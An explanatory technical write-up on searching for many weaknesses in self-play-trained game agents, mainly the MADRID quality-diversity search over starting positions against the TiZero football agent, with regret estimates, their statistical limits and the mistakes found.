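# Searching for diverse weaknesses in trained multi-agent policies

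## Agents trained by self-play, and what counts as a weakness

Computer programs that learn a game by trial and error now beat the best human players at Go, chess, poker and some video games. Many of these programs also have weak spots, such as positions they misplay every time or unusual opponents they cannot handle. Researchers usually look for a weak spot by training one new opponent against the program until the opponent wins. Fewer studies look for many different weak spots in a single search. A leading example is *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024), which searches for starting positions from which TiZero, a strong football-playing agent, makes mistakes.

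An agent is a program that observes a game and acts in it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that takes in the current state of the game and returns a probability for each available action. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays, receives a numerical reward (for instance, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and adjusts its policy to increase its expected reward. After training, developers typically freeze the policy. The target policy is a frozen policy that someone wants to find weaknesses in; papers about attacks call it the victim.

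*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. The opponents improve along with the agent, and training doesn't require human games. Most games that researchers study this way are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Why a high win rate says little about the worst case

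Developers mostly report an agent's strength as a win rate, the share of games it wins against a set of opponents from the usual starting position. The same win rate can result from bad luck or from a consistent weakness. If a policy wins 98 games in 100, its two losses may be unrelated bad luck, or they may be the only games that happened to reach a kind of position the policy always misplays. In the second case, an opponent who can steer towards that position wins nearly every time.

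Self-play guards against exploitable weaknesses to some extent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) points out that easily found exploits tend to turn up during self-play, and training then removes them. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, but actual training runs are not guaranteed to do so. One obstacle is non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that keeps adapting to its latest opponent can cycle through the same strategies forever.

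It is less clear than it used to be how much damage this does in practice. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports that naive self-play can produce policies that lose as heavily as possible in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves. But in the paper's 7,000 training runs on five such games, specialised algorithms that other researchers had designed to avoid this problem did no better than ordinary, well-tuned algorithms in self-play.

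Gaps also have a simpler cause. A policy learns from the positions that arise in its training games, and when the same network plays both sides, large regions of the game may hardly arise. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that a Go agent whose only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning may explore too little, and may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that fails on unusual shapes. This is a reasonable guess, which they consider the most likely explanation left after ruling out another. In team games, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues expect the problem in two forms, because teammates can grow too used to both the settings they trained in and the teams they trained against.

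### Best response, exploitability and regret

The worst case has an exact definition. Fix one policy, and consider every possible opponent. The opponent that earns the most against that policy is its best response. Exploitability is how much the best response earns beyond what it would earn against perfect play:

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^*$$

Here $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the average score of an opponent $\pi'$ against the policy $\pi$, and $v^*$ is the value of the game, the average score the opponent's side gets when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors $v^*$ is 0, and only a policy that plays the three moves equally often has exploitability 0. A policy that always plays rock has exploitability 1, because paper always beats it. A policy that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, has exploitability $\frac{1}{4}$, because it loses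 an average of $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$ of a point per game to an opponent that always plays paper.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) notes that an equilibrium player, in return for its safety, gives up whatever it could have gained by exploiting a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often only breaks even on average against someone who always plays scissors, while always playing rock wins every game. A tournament against weak players can therefore rank constant rock above the even mix, even though constant rock is more exploitable.

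Calculating exploitability exactly requires a pass through the whole tree of possible games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) call this intractable for large games and train an approximate best response instead. Rudolph and colleagues calculated exploitability exactly for games with as many as 29 billion states, at roughly 30 to 90 seconds per policy. Go has about $10^{172}$ states, too many for exact calculation. A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response does at least as well as any trained opponent and possibly much better.

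Exploitability is also a maximum, so it measures how severe a policy's worst weakness is but not how many weaknesses the policy has. A policy with one fatal weakness can have the same exploitability as a policy with fifty.

Regret suits a search for many weaknesses better, because a tester can compute it separately for each situation. It is how much more the best policy would have earned than the target policy did in the same situation. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues define it for a level, which is one concrete starting configuration of a game, such as the positions of 20 footballers and the ball:

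$$\text{regret}(\ell) = V_{\ell}(b, t) - V_{\ell}(t, t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the level, $t$ is the target policy, $b$ is the best policy, and $V_{\ell}(x, y)$ is the average reward $x$ gets against $y$ when they play from that level. The opponent is the target policy in both terms, and only the player facing it changes.

Regret is the best policy's score minus the target policy's score. The subtraction matters because some positions are hopeless. If an opposing striker has the ball a metre from an empty goal, any team concedes. The target policy and the best policy both score −1, so the regret is 0 and the loss doesn't count as a mistake. If the target policy draws from a position where better play would have won, the regret is 1. Nobody knows the best policy for football, so the usual substitute is a reference policy that does better than the target from the same position, though it is often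 weaker overall. Apart from measurement noise, regret measured this way is never higher than the true regret.

### What a tester can vary

A tester who freezes the target policy has to decide what to change around it. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2025) calls for agents that are robust to changes in the environment, opponents and collaborators. Each type of change needs a different kind of test.

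The most familiar way to search for weaknesses is to change the opponent. If the trained policy loses, the loss is hard to dismiss, because the game starts normally, the new opponent makes only legal moves, and anyone who copies that opponent can expect to win too. However, each opponent requires its own training run.

A tester can avoid most of that work by changing the starting state. A level is a list of numbers, so a program can alter it at random and play out a short stretch of the game. This method reaches situations that ordinary games almost never produce, so a failure there is weaker evidence of a weakness. The policy does make a mistake, but there might be no way for an opponent to bring about that position.

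In a cooperative game, the players share one reward, and the search varies the partner. For example, two robots that learned together to pass each other in a corridor might both keep left. Either would crash if paired with an equally sensible robot that keeps right. Self-play scores would never show this, since they only measure how well a policy plays with itself. The relevant test is cross-play, in which two different policies play together, as partners or as opponents. Samvelyan argues that the strengths and weaknesses of other players can show up differently from one environment to the next, which is a reason to vary players and environments together when the budget allows.

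### How AlphaZero-style programs choose a move

Several of the strongest Go and chess programs follow the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained from only the rules in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and a number estimating how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win (the value). The program then looks ahead with a tree search. It follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, and uses the result to update its averages for the moves that led there. After repeating this many times, it plays a move that it followed often from the current position, usually the most frequent one. The network trains on the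 resulting self-play games, learning to predict who won and to imitate the move choices of the search, which gives the next round of search a better starting point.

The number of positions the search examines before a move is the number of visits, and more visits mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that a 2022 network of KataGo, an open-source Go program of this type, plays like a top-100 European player with no search at all, and far better than any human with 4,096 visits. Search does not spread those visits evenly. At each step on its own side's turn it prefers the move $c$ with the highest value of

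$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha \, p(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{N - 1}}{1 + n(c)}$$

where $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average evaluation found so far after that move, $p(c)$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ and $n(c)$ count the positions examined from here and after that move, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between exploring and sticking with what looks good. With $\alpha$ at 1, an unexamined move with probability 0.001 gets a bonus of about 0.01 when $N$ is 100 and about 0.1 when $N$ is 10,000. So if the network gives a vital move almost no chance, a short search may never look at it, and a longer one may find it late. Visits repair many errors of the network, but they depend on the same network for where to look and for what a position is worth.

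### Searching for many solutions at once

Ordinary optimisation looks for the single best solution to a problem. Quality-diversity search returns a whole collection, in which each member is the best found of its kind. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Its user chooses a score and also a few features that describe a solution, then divides the range of those features into cells. The resulting grid, the archive, holds at most one solution per cell. After putting some random solutions into the archive, the algorithm repeats five steps:

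1. Select one of the stored solutions at random.
2. Mutate it, which means making a randomly altered copy.
3. Score the copy.
4. Describe the copy by its features, which determines its cell.
5. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the occupant; otherwise throw it away.

In a small example, the position of the ball on a football pitch 100 metres long defines four cells: A (0 to 25 metres), B (25 to 50), C (50 to 75) and D (75 to 100). Each solution is a level, and its score is the regret of a target policy. The archive starts with two random levels, one with the ball at 30 metres and regret 0.2, and the other with the ball at 80 metres and regret 0.9.

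In the first iteration, the algorithm selects the level in B and shifts the players and the ball a little in a copy. The copy has the ball at 20 metres and a regret of 0.4, so it belongs in A, which is empty, and the algorithm stores it there. In the second iteration, the algorithm selects the level in D and produces a copy with the ball at 70 metres and a regret of 0.6. Its regret is lower than its parent's, but the algorithm keeps it because it belongs in C, which is empty. In the third iteration, the algorithm selects the level in A and produces a copy with the ball at 35 metres and a regret of 0.5. This copy belongs in B, where it replaces a level with a regret of only 0.2.

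| Regret stored in each cell | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | 0.2 | empty | 0.9 |
| After iteration 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | empty | 0.9 |
| After iteration 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| After iteration 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Given the same two starting levels, a simple search for one maximum would have kept the level with regret 0.9 and mutated only that. It would have rejected the copy with regret 0.6, and with small mutations it would hardly have left the far end of the pitch. It would have returned one level, with the ball at 80 metres, which is the worst failure in the table, and left the other three cells unknown. The final level in B descends from the old level in B by way of A. Mouret and Clune found such detours common when they traced the ancestry of good solutions.

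They also compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary search for performance alone, using small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, with 20 runs of each method. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid and also found better single networks, probably because searching only for better performance leads to dead ends in that problem. Even random sampling filled more cells than the performance-only search. The paper describes itself as an early draft and none of its problems is a game, so its results are a reason to try the method on game-playing agents but not strong evidence that it will work there.

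In any domain, the diversity of the weaknesses found depends on the features that define the archive's cells. A team that does not understand the offside rule may fail in all four cells of the toy grid, and the archive would then list one weakness four times. Two unrelated mistakes with the ball in the same quarter of the pitch compete for one cell, and the archive keeps only the more serious one. Features can also describe behaviour instead of position. *DEI* (2026) evolves small programs that compete for a shared memory, and sorts them partly by how much of that memory they touch. With either kind of feature, someone has to choose the features before knowing what the weaknesses look like.

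Attacks on the Go program KataGo give some reason to expect many weaknesses and some reason to expect few. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that found a trick for beating KataGo, and after they blocked that trick, the same kind of training found a very different one. Tseng and colleagues attacked versions of KataGo with defences against the later trick, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on it. Neither result shows how many other ways to win remain once an attack has found one, or whether a search designed for variety would find them.

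## TiZero football: how the search for losing positions works

Football suits a search over starting states because a tester can put the players and the ball anywhere on the pitch and start play from there. Samvelyan and colleagues' search, MADRID, looks for arrangements of players from which TiZero does worse than another policy does in its place. The mistakes MADRID found include own goals and passes to offside teammates.

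### The simulator

Google Research Football is an open-source simulator in which programs control the footballers. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019) modelled it on popular football video games. Two teams of 11 play under the standard rules, including offside, fouls, cards, corners and penalties. A match lasts five minutes, or 3,000 steps at ten steps a second. Both teams have the same set of players, who differ in speed and accuracy and tire during the match.

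At each step a player takes one of 19 actions. Eight make the player run in a particular direction, and four kick the ball (a short pass, a high pass, a long pass and a shot). The other seven start or stop a sprint, start or stop a dribble, stop the player's movement, make a sliding tackle, or do nothing. Running and sprinting continue until the player takes the action that stops them.

A team earns +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. The physics are partly random by default, so the same shot may go in once and miss the next time. One game from a given position is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy plays it.

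The simulator also comes with a rule-based bot. Its difficulty setting runs from 0 to 1 and controls how quickly the bot reacts and makes decisions. Researchers can change the length of a game, the number of players and their starting positions. MADRID depends on being able to change the starting positions.

### How TiZero learned the game

TiZero plays full 11-against-11 football. Lin, Huang and colleagues (*TiZero*, 2023) trained it from scratch, without recordings of anyone else's matches. It controls the ten outfield players, while simple rules move the goalkeeper. All ten share one neural network, which receives the player's identity as part of its input. Each player chooses its action based on its own observation, a list of 268 numbers about itself, the ball, the other players and the state of the match, including flags for teammates who may be offside.

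Goals are rare in a full match, so an untrained policy would almost never receive a reward. Lin and colleagues therefore began training with ten stages of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the players and the ball started close to the opponents' goal, and the opponents were slow and tired quickly. Whenever TiZero did well enough, it moved to a stage with a start further from the goal and stronger opponents, until it faced a whole opposing team. The opponent at each stage was a copy of TiZero from the stage before. TiZero also received small rewards for keeping the ball and for passes that led to goals, and small penalties when its players bunched together or left the pitch.

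After these stages, TiZero trained against a growing pool of its own earlier versions. It first played 80% of its games against the most recently saved version and 20% against older ones. Once it won four games in five against the most recent version, it moved on to the whole pool, and met each opponent $j$ with a probability proportional to

$$(1 - p_j)^2$$

where $p_j$ is the share of games TiZero wins against that opponent. An opponent that TiZero beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats nine times in ten has a weight of 0.01, so the harder opponent appears 25 times as often. When TiZero's average win rate over the pool passed 80%, the current version joined the pool and the cycle began again. Lin and colleagues intended this as a remedy for non-transitivity, since a policy that keeps meeting the old opponents it struggles with can't simply forget how to beat them.

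Training TiZero took 45 days on 800 CPUs and two A100 GPUs. In a comparison with six other systems, it won 85% of its matches, drew 8.5% and lost 6.5%. It also ranked first on a public competition platform in October 2022, with a win rate of 95.8%. Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025) try to shorten this training in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games*, and they still treat TiZero as the state of the art.

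All these results come from ordinary matches. TiZero practised from different starting positions, but the curriculum moved the start along a planned path from the opponents' goal back to the normal game, and the long second phase stayed at the hardest setting. Lin and colleagues otherwise varied the start only by inserting a stretch of random actions so that training games began differently. TiZero therefore had far more varied practice against opponents, at least those descended from itself, than with unusual arrangements of players. This makes varying the starting position a promising way to look for weaknesses.

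### Levels and the archive

A level in MADRID is a list of 42 numbers, the $x$ and $y$ coordinates of 20 outfield players and the ball. The goalkeepers always start near their own goals. The search begins with random levels, in which every $x$ lies between −0.9 and 0.9 and every $y$ between −0.4 and 0.4, which covers most of the pitch. The players need not be in formation, so a random level can leave one side of the pitch empty or put a team's whole defence behind the ball.

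Play from a level lasts at most 128 steps, or 12.8 seconds of match time, and ends as soon as either team scores. It continues if the ball goes out or possession changes, and the offside rule applies throughout. MADRID therefore tests how a team handles a situation over the next few seconds, and would not detect a plan that fails only after a minute of play.

The archive divides the pitch into 160 equal cells and assigns each level to a cell by the position of the ball. The positions of the 20 players do not affect the assignment. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the ball because its position covers both attacking and defending, in either half.

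Another axis of the archive lists 51 reference policies. Of these, 48 are versions of TiZero that its developers saved during training, and the other three are built-in bots with difficulty settings of 0.05 (easy), 0.5 (medium) and 0.95 (hard). The archive has 160 × 51 = 8,160 places, each for one reference policy and one part of the pitch. A place can hold one level, the one with the ball in that part of the pitch from which that policy has outperformed TiZero by the most.

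This is a slightly unusual problem for MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune designed the algorithm for cases where nobody knows in advance which solutions will land in which cell, and they call it unnecessary where a user can step directly from cell to cell. In football, a tester can place the ball in any cell but must still search over the other 40 numbers, because only some arrangements of players make TiZero go wrong. A shared archive could help with that search. If TiZero misplays a certain gap in a defence, it may well misplay the same gap with the ball five metres to the left, and a level from one cell would then be a good starting point for the search in the next. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which such a shared search found better solutions in each cell than separate searches did.

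### Estimating regret from eight short games

Since nobody has the best policy for football, MADRID estimates TiZero's regret on a level with a reference policy:

$$\widehat{\text{regret}}(\ell, r) = V_{\ell}(r, t) - V_{\ell}(t, t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the level, $r$ is the reference policy and $t$ is TiZero. The value $V_{\ell}(x, y)$ is $x$'s average result against $y$ from level $\ell$, with +1 if $x$ scores, 0 if neither side scores and −1 if $y$ scores.

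Suppose the two teams are yellow and blue. TiZero controls blue in both terms. The reference policy controls yellow in the first term, and TiZero controls yellow in the second. If yellow does better under the reference policy than under TiZero, from the same position and against the same opponent, then TiZero could have played yellow better.

Because of the chance in the physics, Samvelyan and colleagues play each of the two match-ups four times. The results from one level might look like this:

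| Result for yellow | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy against TiZero | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.75 |
| TiZero against TiZero | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The reference policy scores in three of its four games, for an average of 0.75, and TiZero concedes in one of its four games against itself, for an average of −0.25. The estimate is the difference, 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1.0, on a scale from −2 to 2. All eight games take at most 1,024 steps, about a third of one full match.

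Other combinations of results also give 1.0. If the reference policy always scores from a position where TiZero never does, TiZero is wasting a chance. If TiZero always concedes from a position where the reference policy never does, TiZero is defending badly. The estimate is the same in both cases, so someone has to watch the games to find out what went wrong.

### A lower bound, but only in expectation

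The best policy does at least as well against TiZero as any reference policy, so if both values were true averages, the estimate could never exceed the true regret. This is why Samvelyan and colleagues call it a lower bound. But four games give only a rough average. If yellow scores half the time and never concedes from a given level, whether TiZero or the reference policy controls it, and even perfect play could do no better, the true regret is 0. The estimate would still be 0.5 or higher about one time in seven, because the reference policy had the luckier four games. If the search tries ten such levels in one cell, the chance that at least one reaches 0.5 is nearly 80%, and the cell keeps the highest estimate. The bound therefore holds on average for a level that a tester picks before seeing any results, but it is less reliable for a level that entered the archive because its results were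 high. The published algorithm does not replay stored levels to check them.

The estimate can also be lower than the true regret. The true regret is never negative, since the best policy does at least as well as TiZero. But the estimate is negative whenever the reference policy plays a level worse than TiZero, and it is 0 when both miss the same easy chance. A low estimate therefore does not prove that TiZero played well.

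### Why a weak reference policy can be useful

MADRID can use reference policies that are weaker than TiZero, because a reference policy only has to do better from one position over 12.8 seconds. In Lin and colleagues' ratings, which are based on match results much like chess ratings, the hard built-in bot has 24.9 points and TiZero has 45.2, so the bot would lose most full matches between them. But if TiZero hesitates in front of an open goal and the bot scores from the same position, TiZero has missed a chance to score, however badly the bot plays the rest of the game.

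A weak reference policy also makes the evidence easier to accept. When an early version of TiZero finds the right move, TiZero's developers can't object that no practical system would have found it, as they could if the comparison were with a perfect player.

Using many reference policies improves the chance that at least one of them handles a given level well. Samvelyan and colleagues take this argument from *MAESTRO* (2023), an earlier paper on training robust agents by some of the same researchers. Their 51 policies are less varied than one might expect, because 48 come from the training run that produced TiZero. If TiZero developed a bad habit in the first days of training and never lost it, nearly all 48 would have it too, and only the three bots could reveal it.

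### One iteration of the search

MADRID fills its archive with random levels for each reference policy and measures their regret. It then follows the five steps of MAP-Elites, except that it selects a stored level together with its reference policy. It mutates a copy of the level by adding Gaussian noise (small random shifts that follow a bell curve) to the coordinates of the players and the ball, and estimates the copy's regret from eight new games. MADRID then compares the copy only with the level stored in the same cell for the same reference policy.

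Suppose the level in the table above is a copy that MADRID made while working with the medium bot. Its parent had the ball near the left touchline, and the noise moved the ball into the next cell, where the medium bot's current level has an estimated regret of 0.5. The copy's estimated regret is 1.0, so it replaces that level, while the parent stays in its own cell. The levels stored for the other 50 reference policies don't change, even in the same part of the pitch.

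A copy of a level always keeps its parent's reference policy, so the archive works like 51 separate archives with 160 cells each. A position that exposes a weakness in TiZero when the medium bot is the reference might also do so when the reference is an early version of TiZero, but the search has to find it again.

The pseudocode in the paper contains a misprint in its last line. It stores the copy's descriptor, meaning the ball's position, in the place meant for the level. With $\ell'$ for the copy, $c'$ for its cell and $r$ for the reference policy, the two assignments should read

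$$P(c', r) \leftarrow \widehat{\text{regret}}(\ell', r), \qquad X(c', r) \leftarrow \ell'$$

where $P$ holds the regret estimates and $X$ holds the levels. An archive that followed the printed version would contain ball positions and no players, and the next iteration would have nothing to mutate. Samvelyan repeats the misprint in a later thesis, while Mouret and Clune's original pseudocode for MAP-Elites has the correct line. Since Samvelyan and colleagues describe in words how whole levels enter the archive, and show games that start from them, the slip is almost certainly confined to the printed listing.

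### What CMA-ME adds

The description of the noise above is simplified. Plain MAP-Elites uses noise of the same size and shape throughout the search. The football experiments used CMA-ME, a variant that adapts the noise to what has worked so far (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019, *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*).

CMA-ME runs several generators of new solutions, which Fontaine and colleagues call emitters. Each emitter draws solutions from a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. After each batch, the type of emitter used in the football experiments ranks the solutions that were added to the archive. Those that filled an empty cell come first, followed by those that replaced an older solution, in order of how much they improved on it. The emitter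 then moves its centre and reshapes its distribution towards the highest-ranked solutions. If no solution in the batch was added, it restarts from a randomly chosen solution in the archive.

Regret might keep rising, for example, as the ball and the nearest attacker move left together. Plain noise shifts the two independently, so it often separates them. An emitter can learn the correlation and start moving them together.

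Fontaine and colleagues tested the method on mathematical test functions and on strategies for the card game Hearthstone. In Hearthstone, it scored more than twice as high as plain MAP-Elites on a standard measure that combines the number of filled cells with the quality of the strategies in them. Samvelyan and colleagues used four emitters but did not run plain MAP-Elites for comparison, so it is unknown how much the adaptive noise helped in football.

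### The cost of the search

A run of 5,000 iterations took about 8.5 days on one V100 graphics processor and ten CPUs. Samvelyan and colleagues used three random seeds for each of the 51 reference policies. If each combination had its own run, as their wording suggests, the search took 153 runs, or about 1,300 days of graphics-processor time and 13,000 days of CPU time. TiZero's own training took 90 days of graphics-processor time and 36,000 days of CPU time, but the comparison is rough because TiZero trained on A100s, which are newer and faster than the V100. Samvelyan and colleagues call the method fast, which describes the test of a single level much better than the whole search. A tester with less computing power could use fewer reference policies, since the search for each one is independent.

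### What changes and what stays fixed

MADRID plays every game against TiZero, varying the starting position and the reference policy used to show that better play was possible. The reference policies all existed before the search began and do not learn during it. The usual attack instead keeps the normal starting position and trains a new opponent.

The regret in MADRID comes from research on training, where it served to choose the levels from which an agent should learn. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) seeks a policy whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. *MAESTRO* extends this aim to games with other players:

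$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{\ell,\, y} \; \big[ V_{\ell}(b, y) - V_{\ell}(\pi, y) \big]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the policy in training, $y$ is the other player, and $b$ is the best policy against $y$ on level $\ell$. MADRID removes the minimum because TiZero is already trained, so $\pi$ is fixed. It also sets $y$ to TiZero and replaces $b$ with a reference policy. This leaves only the maximum over levels, which the archive splits into a separate maximum for each cell and each reference policy.

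Because MADRID involves no learning, it doesn't require access to the internals of TiZero's network. It only runs TiZero and counts goals. A tester needs a simulator that can start from any position and some policies to compare. The three bots come with the simulator, and Shiyu Huang, one of TiZero's developers, gave Samvelyan and colleagues access to the 48 saved versions.

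## TiZero football: what the search found and how much it shows

MADRID found levels all over the pitch from which weaker policies did better than TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues watched games from the highest-scoring levels and named eleven weaknesses. Some of these, such as TiZero's constant sprinting, are convincing without any statistics. The regret scores are weaker evidence, because the search keeps the highest of many noisy scores.

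### Comparison with two simpler searches

Samvelyan and colleagues also ran two simpler searches, with three random seeds for each reference policy. The random baseline draws a new random level every time and keeps no archive. The targeted baseline also draws random levels but stores the best one for each cell, so it differs from the main search only in that it doesn't mutate stored levels.

The random baseline's average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero plays a typical random level about as well as the reference policies, or slightly better. This rules out one explanation of MADRID's results, that any strange arrangement of players makes TiZero play badly but not other policies. The levels where TiZero does badly are exceptions, and a tester has to search for them. The average may be low partly because many random levels produce no goal within 12.8 seconds, whoever is playing.

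The targeted baseline kept up with MADRID in the early iterations and fell behind later. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the gap to MADRID's archive, because slightly altering a level where TiZero already plays badly is more likely to expose a weakness than sampling a new level at random. The comparison supports their choice of MAP-Elites, but it also shows that the advantage of mutation appears only in later iterations. In a short run, a tester would do about as well by sampling random levels and keeping the best.

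That matters because each full run took 8.5 days. Samvelyan and colleagues call MADRID fast compared with attacks that train an opponent, but they did not train such an opponent against TiZero, so their results don't show which approach finds a first weakness sooner.

### Where the regret was highest

In about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy outperformed TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining games ended without a goal. Samvelyan attributes those goalless games to chance in the simulator. Both percentages describe levels that the search kept because TiZero did badly there, so they don't measure how often TiZero goes wrong in general, and the random baseline is a better guide to that.

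Reference policies from late in TiZero's training exposed larger regret than early ones, and the three built-in bots exposed about as much as versions from the middle. The regret roughly follows the reference policy's playing strength. In the ratings by Lin and colleagues, the first stage of training brought TiZero to just below the hard bot, and the long second stage took it far beyond. A stronger reference policy presumably takes more of the chances that TiZero wastes. Weak reference policies can still reveal mistakes, as MADRID's design assumes, but these are smaller on average.

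Samvelyan and colleagues show that the archive for one reference policy, a saved version called TiZero-048, began with a few low-regret levels and ended with high regret across the whole pitch. Regret tended to be highest with the ball near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. The short games probably explain some of this pattern. A team that loses the ball in midfield may well concede as a result, but often after the 12.8-second game has ended, in which case the mistake adds nothing to the regret estimate.

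One level in this archive had an estimated regret of 1.75 out of a maximum of 2, so seven of the eight games went as badly as possible for TiZero and one ended goalless. From the same position and against the same opponent, the reference policy almost always scored, while TiZero almost always conceded.

### The eleven weaknesses

TiZero's most basic mistake is that it often passes to players who are clearly offside. A player is offside when he is in the opponents' half and closer to their goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. If a teammate passes to him there, the other team gets a free kick. In the published example, the reference policy keeps the ball instead of passing, runs at the goal and scores.

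Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. Its input includes flags for teammates who may be offside, so it had the information it needed. The mistake also can't be ruining its ordinary matches, since Lin and colleagues report that 73% of TiZero's passes reach a teammate, the highest share among the seven systems they compared. One possible explanation is that TiZero's attackers seldom stand far behind the defence in ordinary matches, while a random level can easily put them there.

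From some levels, a TiZero player with the ball turns and shoots into TiZero's own net, with no opponent forcing the error. Reference policies starting from the same positions counterattack and often score. It is unclear whether TiZero ever scores such own goals in a normal match. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it conceded about 1.15 goals per match (it scored 3.42, with an average goal difference of 2.27), but their statistics don't separate own goals from the rest.

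The other two mistakes that stand out both involve sprinting. TiZero's players sprint throughout the game. In defence they try to block an opponent's path and rarely tackle, which works badly against someone who moves slowly with the ball. In one example, an opponent controlled by the reference policy walks past three defenders and scores. Self-play may have hidden this weakness. TiZero trained against earlier versions of itself, and if they sprinted too, its defenders had little practice against a player who slows down.

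This example fits the definition of regret indirectly. Regret measures what TiZero failed to earn in the reference policy's place, here as the attacking team, but the mistake that Samvelyan and colleagues describe is the defenders'. The estimate is high because TiZero's defenders can't stop a slow run and its attackers never try one.

TiZero also misses easy chances in front of the goalkeeper because it keeps sprinting when it shoots. In this simulator, players are noticeably more likely to score if they stop sprinting first, as the reference policies do. Self-play can't have hidden this weakness in the same way, since better shots would have earned more goals against any opponent. Samvelyan and colleagues do not say whether the policies that stop sprinting include earlier versions of TiZero or only the bots, so TiZero may have lost the habit during training or may never have learned it.

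The remaining seven weaknesses are more ordinary:

| Weakness | What TiZero does | What the reference policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Poor shooting position | Shoots from a narrow angle, and the goalkeeper blocks the ball | Moves towards the centre of the goal first, then scores |
| Failure to pass | Runs at the goal and shoots, and the goalkeeper blocks the ball | Passes to a better-placed teammate, who scores |
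| Hesitation | Waits in front of goal until the goalkeeper takes the ball | Shoots at once and scores |
| Missed chance | Runs backwards, although the attacker could reach the ball before the goalkeeper | Gets to the ball first and scores |
| Aimless running | Sprints back and forth with the ball over the same spot | Attacks the goal and often scores |
| Poor defensive position | Sends a defender along a path that leaves the attacker room to shoot | Runs towards the attacker and blocks the attempt |
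| Team running the wrong way | Runs back to its own goal while the ball is near the opponents' goal, leaving one attacker alone | Moves the attacker into a better position and often scores |

The bots were especially useful for exposing two of these weaknesses. Hesitation was the most common weakness in the levels found with the bots as reference policies. TiZero is also reluctant to pass to better-placed teammates, which all three bots do reliably. This supports including a few reference policies from outside TiZero's own training run.

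### How much of the regret is luck

The archive keeps the highest of many noisy estimates, and an example shows how much luck can inflate them. Suppose that every level in one cell is like the one described earlier, from which the attacking team scores in half its games and never concedes, under either policy, and the true regret is 0. Each game then earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, which gives a variance of $\frac{1}{4}$. The average of four games has a quarter of that variance, and the estimate is the difference between two such averages, so its standard deviation is

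$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{16}} \approx 0.35$$

A single estimate is therefore often wrong by a third of a goal, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. Keeping the best of several estimates removes that balance. A run of 5,000 iterations over 160 cells tests about 31 levels per cell if each iteration tests one level. The real number is probably higher, since the football experiments used four emitters. With 30 levels per cell, the highest estimate would be distributed as follows:

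| Highest of 30 estimates when the true regret is 0 | Share of cells |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 55% |
| 1.0 | 11% |

The average is about 0.7. In almost every cell, the reference policy would appear to outperform TiZero. It would also appear to score in about 85% of its games from the stored levels, although its true rate is 50%. So the reported figures of 90% and 70% are not enough on their own to tell whether the archive is full of real weaknesses or lucky results.

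The example is deliberately unfavourable. If neither policy ever scores from a position, the estimate is always 0 and luck can't affect it. But only levels with frequent goals can produce high estimates, so the archive tends to keep those levels, and copies of them will often have frequent goals too. MADRID's lead over the targeted baseline might therefore come partly from finding levels with more random results rather than worse mistakes. Running three seeds doesn't correct for this, because the same selection inflates the scores in all three runs.

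The archive for TiZero-048 requires particular caution. Judging by its number, TiZero-048 was probably the last of the 48 saved versions, and Lin and colleagues report that TiZero's rating levelled off towards the end of training. If TiZero-048 played exactly like the final TiZero, both terms of the regret estimate would measure the same match-up, and every high score in that archive would be due to luck. Samvelyan and colleagues do not report how much the two differ, and policies with similar ratings can still handle particular positions very differently.

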